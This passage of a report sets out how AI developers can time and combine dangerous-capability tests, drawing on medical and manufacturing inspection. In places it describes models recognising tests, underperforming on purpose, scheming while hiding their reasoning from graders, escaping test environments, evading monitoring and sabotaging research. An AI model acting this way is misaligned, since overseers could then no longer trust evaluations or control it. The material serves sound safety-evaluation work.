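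Repeated positives have the same weakness. A flawed question or an over-generous grader can produce false positives at five checkpoints in a row, so the fifth positive adds little evidence to the first. Confirming a positive therefore requires a different test.

The suite may also become less sensitive as training continues. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed signs of recognising tests in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. If a capability emerges late in training, the model could therefore be at its best at recognising the suite by then.

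Repeating one suite is still a good way to track change. Because the questions stay the same, the effect of which ones the testers happened to choose largely cancels out when they compare two checkpoints. Repeating the suite can also catch a model that has crossed the threshold since the last test, but it gives little new reason to trust the earlier negative results.

### Estimating the overlap

If a developer knows which models are dangerous, it can estimate the overlap by counting how often two tests fail on the same model. *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, from the manual for the statistics package epiR, gives an example with 176 salmon known to have a viral disease. One test missed 38 of them and the other missed 13. Independent misses would have overlapped on about 3 fish, but these overlapped on 9. Among 574 healthy fish, the false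 alarms barely overlapped, so the overlap needs to be estimated separately for misses and false alarms.

AI developers rarely have known cases. Latent-class models are designed to work without them by treating each subject's true state as hidden. They estimate the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain how often each combination of results occurs. But many different sets of values can fit the results equally well.

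Dendukuri and Joseph show this with 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who took two tests for a parasitic worm. The stool test was positive for 25% of them and the blood test for 77%. The data fit a 25% infection rate with a perfect stool test as well as they fit a 77% rate with a perfect blood test. Two tests give four combinations of results, and so three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, or seven with the covariances. Three tests give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is enough only if the analyst assumes no overlap.

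Standard methods need at least four tests to estimate dependence as well. Dendukuri and Joseph instead add experts' prior estimates of each test's accuracy, but those estimates still influence the answer no matter how much data is collected. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that assuming the wrong form of dependence biases the results, and that with few tests the mistake may not be detectable from the data. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes the same limitation for AI graders, whose verdicts, without an answer key, are consistent with both independent and correlated errors.

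The 2016 paper is more reassuring, since ignoring moderate dependence usually caused little bias in its simulations. But a model that recognises every test, or a topic missing from every test, could create very strong dependence. AI developers also have far fewer cases than doctors do.

According to NIH, the US medical research agency, later work by Albert and Dodd showed that checking the truth for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to how the tests are assumed to depend on each other. An AI developer can use models with planted capabilities as the cases where the truth is known. If it ran both of the worked example's tests on 100 such models, it should expect 1 or 2 models to be missed by both tests if the misses are independent, and about 7 if their correlation is 0.5. The developer should hide the capabilities in several ways, because an experiment with only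 one hiding method measures how the tests' misses overlap for that method alone.

When users or outside testers find a capability that a developer overlooked, the developer can use this real case to record which of its tests missed the capability and why. A count of these cases will be too low because it leaves out capabilities that nobody ever finds. New evidence can also show that earlier confidence was too high. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

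### Choosing tests that fail differently

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a safety method that fails in different circumstances from existing ones, even if it is less reliable by itself. The worked example supports this for tests. With a correlation of 0.5, the confirmatory test has an overall sensitivity of 0.85 but catches only 31% of the dangerous models that the screening test misses. A test with a sensitivity of 0.70 whose misses were independent of the screening test's would catch 70% of those models, raising net sensitivity under the any-positive rule to 0.97 instead of 0.93. It would be the better second test if it produced no more false alarms and took no more effort to run.

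To find such a test, a developer can list what its existing tests depend on and look for one that depends on something else. For example, if it already has a biology quiz graded by an AI, it can add a laboratory study with novices, which checks practical skills and is judged by a physical result. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Records of internal use come from real work, so they are less likely to be distorted by a model recognising that it is being tested, although employees seldom ask the model to do dangerous tasks.

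Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. Li and colleagues found that having another model rewrite the last few messages did not remove the original writer's style, so this method needs checking too. Developers with access to a model's internal activity can suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which it did.

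An outside team brings different habits and may think of capabilities the developer overlooked. Anthropic reports that METR's testing of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 generation was consistent with its own assessment. Such agreement adds less if outside testers borrow the developer's prompts, tasks and graders, because they will probably repeat its mistakes. Outside testers should choose their own methods and record their conclusions before seeing the developer's results.

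## How far apart to space the tests

A developer that repeats its testing to catch new crossings must decide how long to wait between tests. The spacing determines how long a newly dangerous model is likely to go unnoticed.

### The delay before a test catches a crossing

Suppose a developer tests after every T units of progress, where a unit might be a month or a model generation. A crossing can happen anywhere between two tests, so the next test comes T/2 later on average. If each test catches a dangerous model with probability s, independently of earlier tests, the developer needs 1/s tests on average to catch it. All but one of these add a further wait of T, so the expected delay is

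T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

With a perfect test, the average delay is half an interval. It rises to 0.61 intervals at a sensitivity of 0.9 and 1.5 intervals at 0.5. For a developer that tests every four months, those last two delays are about two and a half months and six months. Some delays will be much longer than the average. At a sensitivity of 0.5, one dangerous model in eight passes three tests in a row.

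Factories have a similar problem with machines that drift out of adjustment between checks. A. J. Duncan published a model of it in 1956, which Singh and Khanday (2016) restate in *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*. Duncan's formula for the delay has the same factor of 1/s − 1/2, plus a tiny correction because a fault is slightly more likely to start early in an interval than late. He also added the time needed to run the test and trace the fault. A laboratory study that takes two months therefore adds two months to the delay, however often the developer runs one.

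### The best interval

More frequent tests shorten the delay but cost more and raise more false alarms. Let c be the average cost of one round of testing, including needless holds. Let λ be the chance of a crossing per unit of progress, and d the harm that an undetected dangerous model does per unit of progress. If crossings are rare, the average loss per unit of progress is

c/T + λ × d × T(1/s − 1/2)

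The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(c / (λ × d × (1/s − 1/2)))

This is Duncan's approximate solution in simpler notation. The best interval is proportional to √(cost of testing / (hazard rate × harm rate)).

In the worked example, suppose that staff use a model that the developer keeps updating, and that λ is 0.02 per generation. A dangerous model causes the 10 units of loss for internal use if it goes undetected for a whole generation. A screening test costs 0.01 units to run, and a confirmatory test costs 20 times as much. The developer can hold the model after any positive screen, or only if the confirmatory test is also positive.

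| | Hold after a positive screen | Hold only if both tests are positive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost per round, with false alarms | 0.11 | 0.032 |
| Sensitivity per round | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| Best interval, in generations | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Loss per generation | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Because the confirmatory test prevents most needless holds, the developer can run rounds of testing twice as often. The all-positive rule did badly when the developer made a single decision at the end of pretraining, because any dangerous model it missed was never held. With repeated rounds, the next round can catch a model that the last one missed, provided the errors in different rounds are independent.

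If a generation takes eight months, 0.45 generations is about three and a half months. For a model in public use, with a loss of 100 units per generation instead of 10, the best interval is about five weeks.

Nobody knows λ or d precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. A developer that overestimates the hazard rate fourfold will test twice as often as it should, but its total loss will be only 25% above the minimum. False alarms can matter more than they seem to. In one of Singh and Khanday's examples, raising the false-alarm rate from 1 in 370 checks to about 1 in 3 roughly quadruples the best interval.

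The interval between tests can vary over time. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* assumes checks are frequent enough to be described by a smoothly varying rate, and finds the best rate when losses grow in proportion to the delay in detecting a failure. It also gives a schedule that minimises the worst-case loss when the probability of failure is unknown. For an AI developer, the hazard rate rises as models approach a danger threshold. In the earlier example with a 16-hour threshold, the base rate rose from 2% to 16% when the previous model could manage 4-hour tasks instead of 2-hour ones. That increase alone makes the best testing rate about three times as high.

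### Misses that persist

Lowering the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.5 raises 1/s − 1/2 from 0.61 to 1.5, so the developer should test about 1.6 times as often. Similarly, *The Impact of Model Assumptions on Personalized Lung Cancer Screening Recommendations* compares several simulation models and finds that those with more sensitive tests are more likely to lead to recommendations for longer gaps between scans.

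This reasoning fails if a test keeps missing the same models. Suppose a test always catches half of all dangerous models and never catches the other half. Its sensitivity is still 0.5, but frequent testing helps only with the half it can catch, and it catches those on the first attempt. The factor 1/s − 1/2 becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the best interval is about 1.6 times longer than for a test with independent errors and a sensitivity of 0.9. Testing less often saves money, which the developer should spend on a different kind of test.

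Doctors have the same worry about stool tests for bowel cancer, which look for traces of blood. *Nonbleeding adenomas* (2016) points out that some growths that can become cancer may not bleed for years, so the test would miss them every time. Estimates of the long-term value of screening had not allowed for this.

### A model in which repeats add nothing

In Bova and colleagues' model, repeating the same tests never helps. Their earlier formula for the chance of missing a crossing also shows how far an estimate of danger may fall short. With any level x in place of the danger threshold, the formula gives the probability that the estimate, which is the highest level the tests detect, is at most x. If the detection rate is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at 1/k below the true level on average.

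Test results carry over from one AI system to the next, so only tests for levels between the old system's capability and the new one's provide new information. If the tests miss a crossing at first, it is discovered only when later systems are capable enough for harder tests to detect. The value of the tests therefore depends on which levels of danger they cover.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 and systems that climb one unit per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak set that has a quarter of its detection rate. Detection rates of 2 (strong) and 0.5 (weak) per unit of danger, falling to 0.1 where coverage is poor, reproduce their results. The third row of the table applies their formula to these rates.

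| Coverage | Crossings missed, strong tests | Crossings missed, weak tests | Average lag when detected, strong | Average lag when detected, weak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even across the scale | almost none | just under 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Good up to 6, poor above | about 10% | 40% | just under 0.5 | 1.27 |
| Poor up to 6, good above | almost none | 12% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Good up to 6, but threshold well above 6 | over 80% | over 80% | about 1 | about 1 |

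The average lag can be misleading by itself. When the weak tests lose their coverage above 6, their average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27, but only because they miss many of the crossings they would otherwise have caught late. A developer should look at the share of missed crossings alongside the average lag.

Tests concentrated above the threshold eventually find most crossings but give little warning. Those concentrated near the current level of capability track recent progress well but may not keep up with a fast advance. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between the two. They also simulate competition that makes developers cut spending on new tests. In the simulation, the estimates stay accurate for a while because the early tests were good, then fall far behind at about the point where systems cross the threshold.

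The model rests on the strong assumptions that people can rank the tests by severity on one scale and that the detection rates are known. It also leaves out false positives, which matter a great deal when the estimate is based on the highest level detected, because one false alarm anywhere in the suite can overstate the danger.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real test suites can produce false positives. They could not work out detection rates from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Their lags illustrate how coverage matters but are not a basis for setting a timetable.

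### Lessons from production lines

Manufacturers have studied where to put inspections for more than 60 years. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains one of the simplest results, which comes from W. Edwards Deming, a writer on quality control. Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a bad part gets through. A company should inspect every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and none if p is smaller. Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than the better of those two options, because the expected saving from inspection is the same for every part.

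In one example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad, but just 0.015% were. The company tested them all anyway and wasted nearly $18 per television. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The store was right to check everything, even though only one transaction in a thousand contained a mistake.

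The rule assumes that the final inspection catches every product with a bad part and passes all others. It also assumes a stable process, so the company must keep sampling enough parts to know that p has not changed. Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that some processes never became good enough for the company to stop inspecting everything.

A developer can adapt the rule to decide which updates to test. In the worked example, a screen before internal use costs 0.11 units, including false alarms, catches 90% of dangerous models and prevents a loss of 10 units for each one it catches. It is worthwhile if the base rate of dangerous models is above 0.11/(0.9 × 10), or about 1.2%. The developer should therefore test a new generation with a base rate of 2%. A small update at 0.2% is below the threshold, but six such updates add up to 1.2%, so the developer should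 test after about every sixth. If later tests might also miss a dangerous model, catching it now prevents a larger loss, so the developer should test sooner.

Two early papers extended this kind of result to whole production lines. Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) chose the location and amount of inspection together and found that the cheapest plan always lies at an extreme. White's *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the best plan inspects either the whole batch or nothing at each stage.

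Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006), in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing*, describe the main trade-off. Inspecting only finished products saves money on inspection, but scrapping a finished product is expensive and the fault may be hard to trace. Inspecting at earlier stages costs more, but a company loses less by scrapping an unfinished product and can trace the fault more easily. Of the 58 inspection papers they surveyed, 32 assumed that inspectors never make mistakes, and only 19 allowed for both false alarms and misses.

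*Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) comes closest of those 19 to the problem of testing AI models. It studies a Hewlett-Packard factory that ran three successive tests on every board. The first measured individual components, the next simulated the board's working conditions and the last tested the assembled product. Later tests could detect subtler defects, but the faults they found were harder to trace and repair. About 55% of the components that failed the first test were actually good.

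In their model, dropping at least one test saved money on each of three representative boards. One needed only the component and product tests, another only the working-conditions test, and the third only the product and working-conditions tests. The expected savings were 20%, 23% and 6.5% of inspection costs. The factory's managers had been leaning towards more component testing and less testing under working conditions. After the study, the engineers dropped the component test for some boards. They believed this saved a lot of money, but could not measure how much.

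AI developers can use the same general approach, working backwards from the last gate and asking at each earlier point whether a test there would save more than it costs. Some tests will not be worth running, and which ones will differ between hazards. Early tests cannot detect abilities that appear only after later training, just as component tests could not detect faults that appeared only when the whole board was running.

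Getting enough data is a bigger problem. Even with thousands of boards a year and a controlled experiment that produced nearly 24,000 measurements, Chevalier and Wein could not estimate the errors precisely enough to find the best cut-offs. They also had little evidence of how changing one test would affect the results of later ones. An AI developer has far fewer cases. Inspection models also commonly assume that customers notice every defect, whereas a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until somebody uses it. A factory can usually repair or scrap a bad board, but a developer may be unable to remove an ability without damaging the rest of the model.

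### Time, computation or capability

A developer can space its tests by calendar time, by the amount of computation used in training or by measured capability. Company policies differ in which they use.

A schedule based on calendar time is the easiest for outsiders to check. It also accounts for changes outside the model, such as better software for running it. But a fixed number of months covers more progress when the field speeds up. A four-month gap covers half a doubling if capabilities double every eight months, and a whole doubling if they double every four.

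Developers know in advance how much computation a training run will use, so they can schedule tests at set points within it. If capability rises with the logarithm of computation, they should test each time the computation doubles rather than after equal increments. Spacing tests by computation works less well after pretraining, when a little further training can add a lot of capability. It also doesn't account for gains that need no training, such as the sevenfold increase in time horizon that AISI got from a larger token budget.

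Measured capability is closest to what the developer cares about, but measuring it requires a test. If a developer waits for a noticeable jump before retesting, the jump may already be too large for its safeguards to handle by the time anyone notices it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this criticism of a developer that promised a new assessment when a model showed "meaningful new capabilities".

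The formula for the best interval suggests a compromise between spacing tests by fixed amounts of time and by fixed gains in capability. If progress becomes twice as fast, the chance of a crossing each month roughly doubles, but the harm per month from an undetected model stays the same. The best interval in months then shrinks by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, instead of 2, so each interval covers about 40% more progress than before.

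A developer can set a limit in each unit and test when it reaches the first of them. For example, it might run the full suite after three months, after training computation doubles, or when the score on a cheap automated benchmark rises by a set amount. The benchmark can detect unexpected gains between scheduled tests, and if it misses them, the other two limits still trigger a test.

### How large a safety buffer should be

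Under its framework, the same developer may test more often if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the framework for never defining this buffer or explaining how it determines the timing of tests. A useful buffer must cover how much the model could improve before the next test and while the developer prepares its response, as well as how much better people may later become at eliciting what the model can already do.

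Take again the developer that regards 16-hour cybersecurity tasks as dangerous and expects one doubling every eight months, with a standard deviation of one doubling. Suppose growth is independent from month to month, and the developer needs two months after a positive result to add safeguards. A model that scores just below the action level can then improve for a full test interval plus two months before the safeguards are in place.

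With tests every four months, the buffer must cover six months of growth. The average is 0.75 doublings, but the developer wants a 95% chance of acting in time:

0.75 + 1.645 × √0.75 ≈ 2.2 doublings

If better prompts and tools could later double the time horizon, the total is about 3.2 doublings. The developer should then act when the measured horizon reaches about 1.8 hours (16/2^3.2). The last column of the table shows the action level if elicitation could instead raise the horizon sevenfold, as AISI's larger token budget did.

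| Months between tests | Doublings of growth to cover | Action level if elicitation could add a factor of 2 | Action level if elicitation could add a factor of 7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.1 hours | 53 minutes |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 hours | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 3.1 | 56 minutes | 16 minutes |

These levels assume that the next test will work. To allow for one missed detection, a developer that tests every four months needs a buffer for ten months of growth instead of six, which means using the lower action levels in the bottom row. Preparing safeguards in advance removes the two-month wait, which raises the action level for four-monthly tests from 1.8 to 2.5 hours when elicitation could add a factor of 2.

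Poor coverage of the danger scale requires a separate buffer. In Bova and colleagues' model with a constant detection rate k, the estimate falls more than 3/k below the true level only 5% of the time. This distance is 1.5 units of danger for the strong tests and 6 units for the weak tests. The threshold is only 5 units above the bottom of the scale, so with the weak tests no action level on the scale would give 95% protection.

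A large buffer also means acting early. On the average trend, a horizon of 1.8 hours comes about two years before one of 16 hours. Stopping work for two years would be hard to justify, so a result at this level should lead to more thorough testing and preparation before it leads to a hold. Better elicitation reduces the buffer needed. If the developer gives the model a large token budget from the start, it no longer has to allow for a sevenfold gain from increasing the budget later. If the remaining room for improvement is only a factor of 2, the developer can wait for a measured horizon of 1.8 hours before acting, instead of 30 minutes. A company that publishes its model's weights needs a larger allowance, because other people can keep improving elicitation for as long as copies exist.

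## What to test at each stage, from pretraining to after release

A developer has to change its tests as the model develops, because a half-trained model can't follow the instructions in most of them and because some harms become possible months before others. The spacing calculations leave this out and treat every round of testing as the same.

### Which tests can wait

The Frontier Model Forum divides tests into relative capability assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already tested. It can clear the new model if the older one was safe without safeguards and the new one is weaker, or if the two are about equally capable and will have the same safeguards. If the new model is stronger, a bottleneck assessment checks whether it has a skill that experts think attackers lack,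 such as laboratory technique. If no such barrier remains, the next step is a threat simulation, in which novices or the model itself attempt a large part of an attack.

Relative assessments take days and bottleneck assessments up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the testers find something worrying. Threat simulations may take too many resources to run on every model, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the general risk from current AI and applying the result to similar models.

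Timing depends mainly on who or what could cause harm. People with few resources usually can't misuse a model until it is widely released, so testing for that risk can finish as late as the day before release. A foreign intelligence service could steal the model during training, fine-tune away its refusals and keep the copy permanently. A model acting on its own could cause harm using only the tools its developer has connected to it. A model that can deceive its developer could also undermine later tests, so the developer should test for the ability to deceive before relying on them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends testing for risks from theft during training, for risks from scheming (a model faking good behaviour to gain power) before internal deployment, and for risks from misuse before release.

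According to the Frontier Model Forum, a large jump in capability calls for earlier and more thorough tests than a small one. A company that can quickly reverse a deployment can gather some of its evidence after release, but this mainly helps with harms that grow gradually and does little against a sudden, severe attack.

### Before training

Before training starts, there is no model to steal or misuse, and the developer has the most options. It can make the model smaller, leave dangerous material out of the training data, tighten security, or prepare harder tests so that the new model doesn't immediately get full marks.

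Some developers exempt training runs that use less than a set amount of computation. The Frontier Model Forum notes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. A better training method can also produce a large jump in capability without a larger run, so computation alone can be a poor guide to capability.

A developer can forecast what a planned model will be able to do by running its tests on smaller models and extending the trend. The most regular trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and falls along a smooth curve as computation increases. Particular abilities are harder to predict. Snell, Wallace and colleagues explain in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that forecasts can be very accurate once existing models have begun to succeed at a task. They cite OpenAI's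 success in predicting such abilities for models trained with 1,000 times as much computation. A developer has no trend to extend if every existing model still scores no better than chance.

Snell and colleagues tried this harder kind of forecast for LLaMA 2, a series of open-weight models from Meta, on a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers used the models' response to fine-tuning to predict that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the series had no larger model.

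A forecast with a twofold range is good enough for deciding which tests to prepare and how much security to buy, but not for skipping a test. If the forecast is too low, the developer may train a dangerous model on poorly protected computers for months.

### During pretraining

Theft is the main danger during pretraining, because few employees can use the model and a raw checkpoint only continues text. The developer can still tighten security, slow the run or stop it.

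Perplexity is the easiest warning sign to measure, and developers can calculate it throughout training. Let p be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over a sample of text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers can measure perplexity on scientific or technical text before ordinary benchmarks work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

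Perplexity can show a change in the pace of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A developer that sees a similar break in its own trend should run its more thorough tests earlier. The break might be partly an artefact of the measurement, since OpenAI had little unseen text to measure on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord has raised this concern, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

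Steady perplexity is much less reassuring. Mowshowitz reads the same figures as showing that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection for his own company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report on his article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3, so a gate that used only loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the higher-scoring o3.

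Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much models improve without a change in perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, about half of recent progress would leave perplexity unchanged.

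Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but their scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes two ways to reduce this variation. The tester can average the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints, or give each of those checkpoints the same questions and use the most common answer to each. Both methods should reduce false alarms but slightly delay the detection of rising capability, because older checkpoints lower the result. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

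### What early checkpoints predict

Testing a raw checkpoint underestimates what the finished model will be able to do, because the checkpoint hasn't had the training that teaches a model to answer questions, plan and use tools. Fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint before testing partly corrects for this, and a competent thief who stole the checkpoint would fine-tune it too.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, measured the difference on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning on that checkpoint raised the score to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, a fifth of the way through pretraining, reinforcement learning alone worked as well as the usual sequence of training on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement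 learning.

Fine-tuning checkpoints from between 4 and 10 billion tokens sometimes failed to improve the model at all, depending on the random seed, and the 18% figure excludes these failures. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing, so a developer should fine-tune several copies of an early checkpoint and use the best result.

Bansal and colleagues also found a predictor that takes less compute, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Checkpoints that did better on this measure before reinforcement learning generally did better after it. For example, a checkpoint that solves a hacking task once in 32 tries averages only 3%, but it can find a solution, and reinforcement learning can make such successes more frequent.

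In these experiments, reinforcement learning helped less on harder, competition-style maths. Adding 10 billion tokens of maths-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain substantially, but making the model four times larger did not. If the same is true of biology, a developer that has added a lot of laboratory material to its training data should test for biological abilities earlier than the model's size would suggest.

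Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict when an ability would appear without it. They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four tests, and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. With more examples, the ability appeared at an earlier checkpoint. Two equations describe the pattern:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

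L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, D is the number of examples and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A sets how steeply it rises. The researchers estimated A, B, k, α and C from the results, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against larger models.

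The table's middle column shows how many times more computation the first successful models needed than the models used for the earliest accurate forecast. The last column converts this ratio into a point in a single training run, where computation grows in proportion to the text processed.

| Test | Forecast reached ahead by a factor of | Equivalent point in one run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 | 23% |
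| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.9 | 26% |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 | 43% |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 | 53% |

On these figures, a developer might get its warning between a quarter and half of the way through pretraining. That leaves time to improve security, but the method isn't reliable enough to replace later tests. The school maths result leaves out a failed forecast that came between two successful ones. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and most of the worst hazards involve agents or long chains of steps.

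Other experiments show why a developer can't simply test the latest raw checkpoint and add a fixed allowance for post-training. *No Second Run* (2026) compared checkpoints before and after fine-tuning and found that raw scores did not fully capture how much each could gain. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave maths training to two checkpoints of one model and then tested both on graduate-level science questions. The checkpoint saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, and the one saved at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The researchers picked these checkpoints because they expected a difference, so typical gaps are probably smaller, but a thief could take either checkpoint.

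Once a developer has post-trained a model, that version is a better guide to the next post-training run than any measurement of the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) used the gains from an existing post-training run to predict which problems a new run of a different type would improve. The median correlation was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. Squared, these mean that the existing run explained about 25% and 11% of the variation, so most of what a new run will improve is still hard to predict.

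Suppose that half of the dangerous models in the worked example show their dangerous capability only after post-training. A screening test on the last pretraining checkpoint then has a sensitivity of 0.45 instead of 0.90. A negative result lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 1.2%, compared with 0.23% for the same test on a finished model. The developer could proceed to internal use with that result but couldn't justify release, where the limit is about 1%.

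### During fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Agent skills can improve quickly at this stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The model may also start running code and using a network during training, so it could attack other systems before deployment, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

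The developer therefore needs short, automated agent tasks that it can repeat every few days. These should cover computer break-ins, escape from a test environment and long projects without supervision. It should run them on a version of the model with the refusals removed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping such a "low-refusal" model for testing, possibly with extra training in the dangerous ability being tested, because even attackers with modest resources can often get around refusals.

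Making a low-refusal version of a model can damage its other skills. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, training on worked solutions lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. If the low-refusal version scores low, testers should check whether the original did better and use the higher of the two scores.

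After a positive result at this stage, the developer can still change the training by isolating the model more strictly, removing the tasks that teach the dangerous skill, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Going back becomes more expensive after a long run.

A model's behaviour may also be easier to interpret during training than afterwards. Apollo Research argued in a 2026 post that outside assessors should examine the whole post-training process, because a model that schemes might learn to hide it before the final checkpoint. Early on, the model would probably need to work out in writing how to satisfy its graders while keeping its own goals, but later it might do this without leaving a trace. The post says that scheming, if it arises, would more likely than not be detectable at some point in training and much harder to find in the finished model, but it describes this judgement as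 very uncertain.

The proposal has three levels of access:

- In checkpoint tests, outsiders supply tests for the developer to run on intermediate versions, or get direct access and run their own.
- In data inspections, they study the material and tasks that the model trained on, and its attempts at those tasks.
- In process reviews, the developer shares a log of the problems it noticed during training and how it responded.

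The log is useful because individually sensible repairs can be harmful in combination. A developer who repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples may teach it to hide its reasoning. Tests on the final checkpoint would not reveal that history.

These assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. The main obstacles are secrecy and inexperience. Developers can keep bulk data on their own machines, but they can't make an assessor forget how a training method works. Nobody has yet found a model that schemes competently in real training, so nobody knows which tests would catch one. Apollo Research says developers could start now with the simplest version, which is to run outsiders' tests on their own checkpoints, and build up to deeper access by practising on old training runs.

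### Before internal deployment

A model deployed internally gets long assignments and access to company code and computers. It could sabotage research or safety work, help staff build its successor faster than the company can control it, or use its access to escape. Tests at this stage should therefore cover autonomy, cybersecurity and AI research, along with the ability to evade monitoring, which Kaplan also wants companies to track.

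The tests should use the same tools, permissions and safeguards that staff will have when they use the model, because a test of a public version with strong safeguards is poor evidence about an internal version with its safeguards switched off. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that models inside the companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing, and that the results companies publish may not represent how they actually used the model.

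Many existing tests of autonomy are now too easy, like AISI's longest cybersecurity tasks. When a model outgrows a test, the test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what its tasks could measure. On one benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results, scores rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in 15 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

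Companies then use evidence from their own work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's research tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Such monitoring produces evidence only after staff have started using the model, so it is more useful for setting the next model's base rate than for gating the current one.

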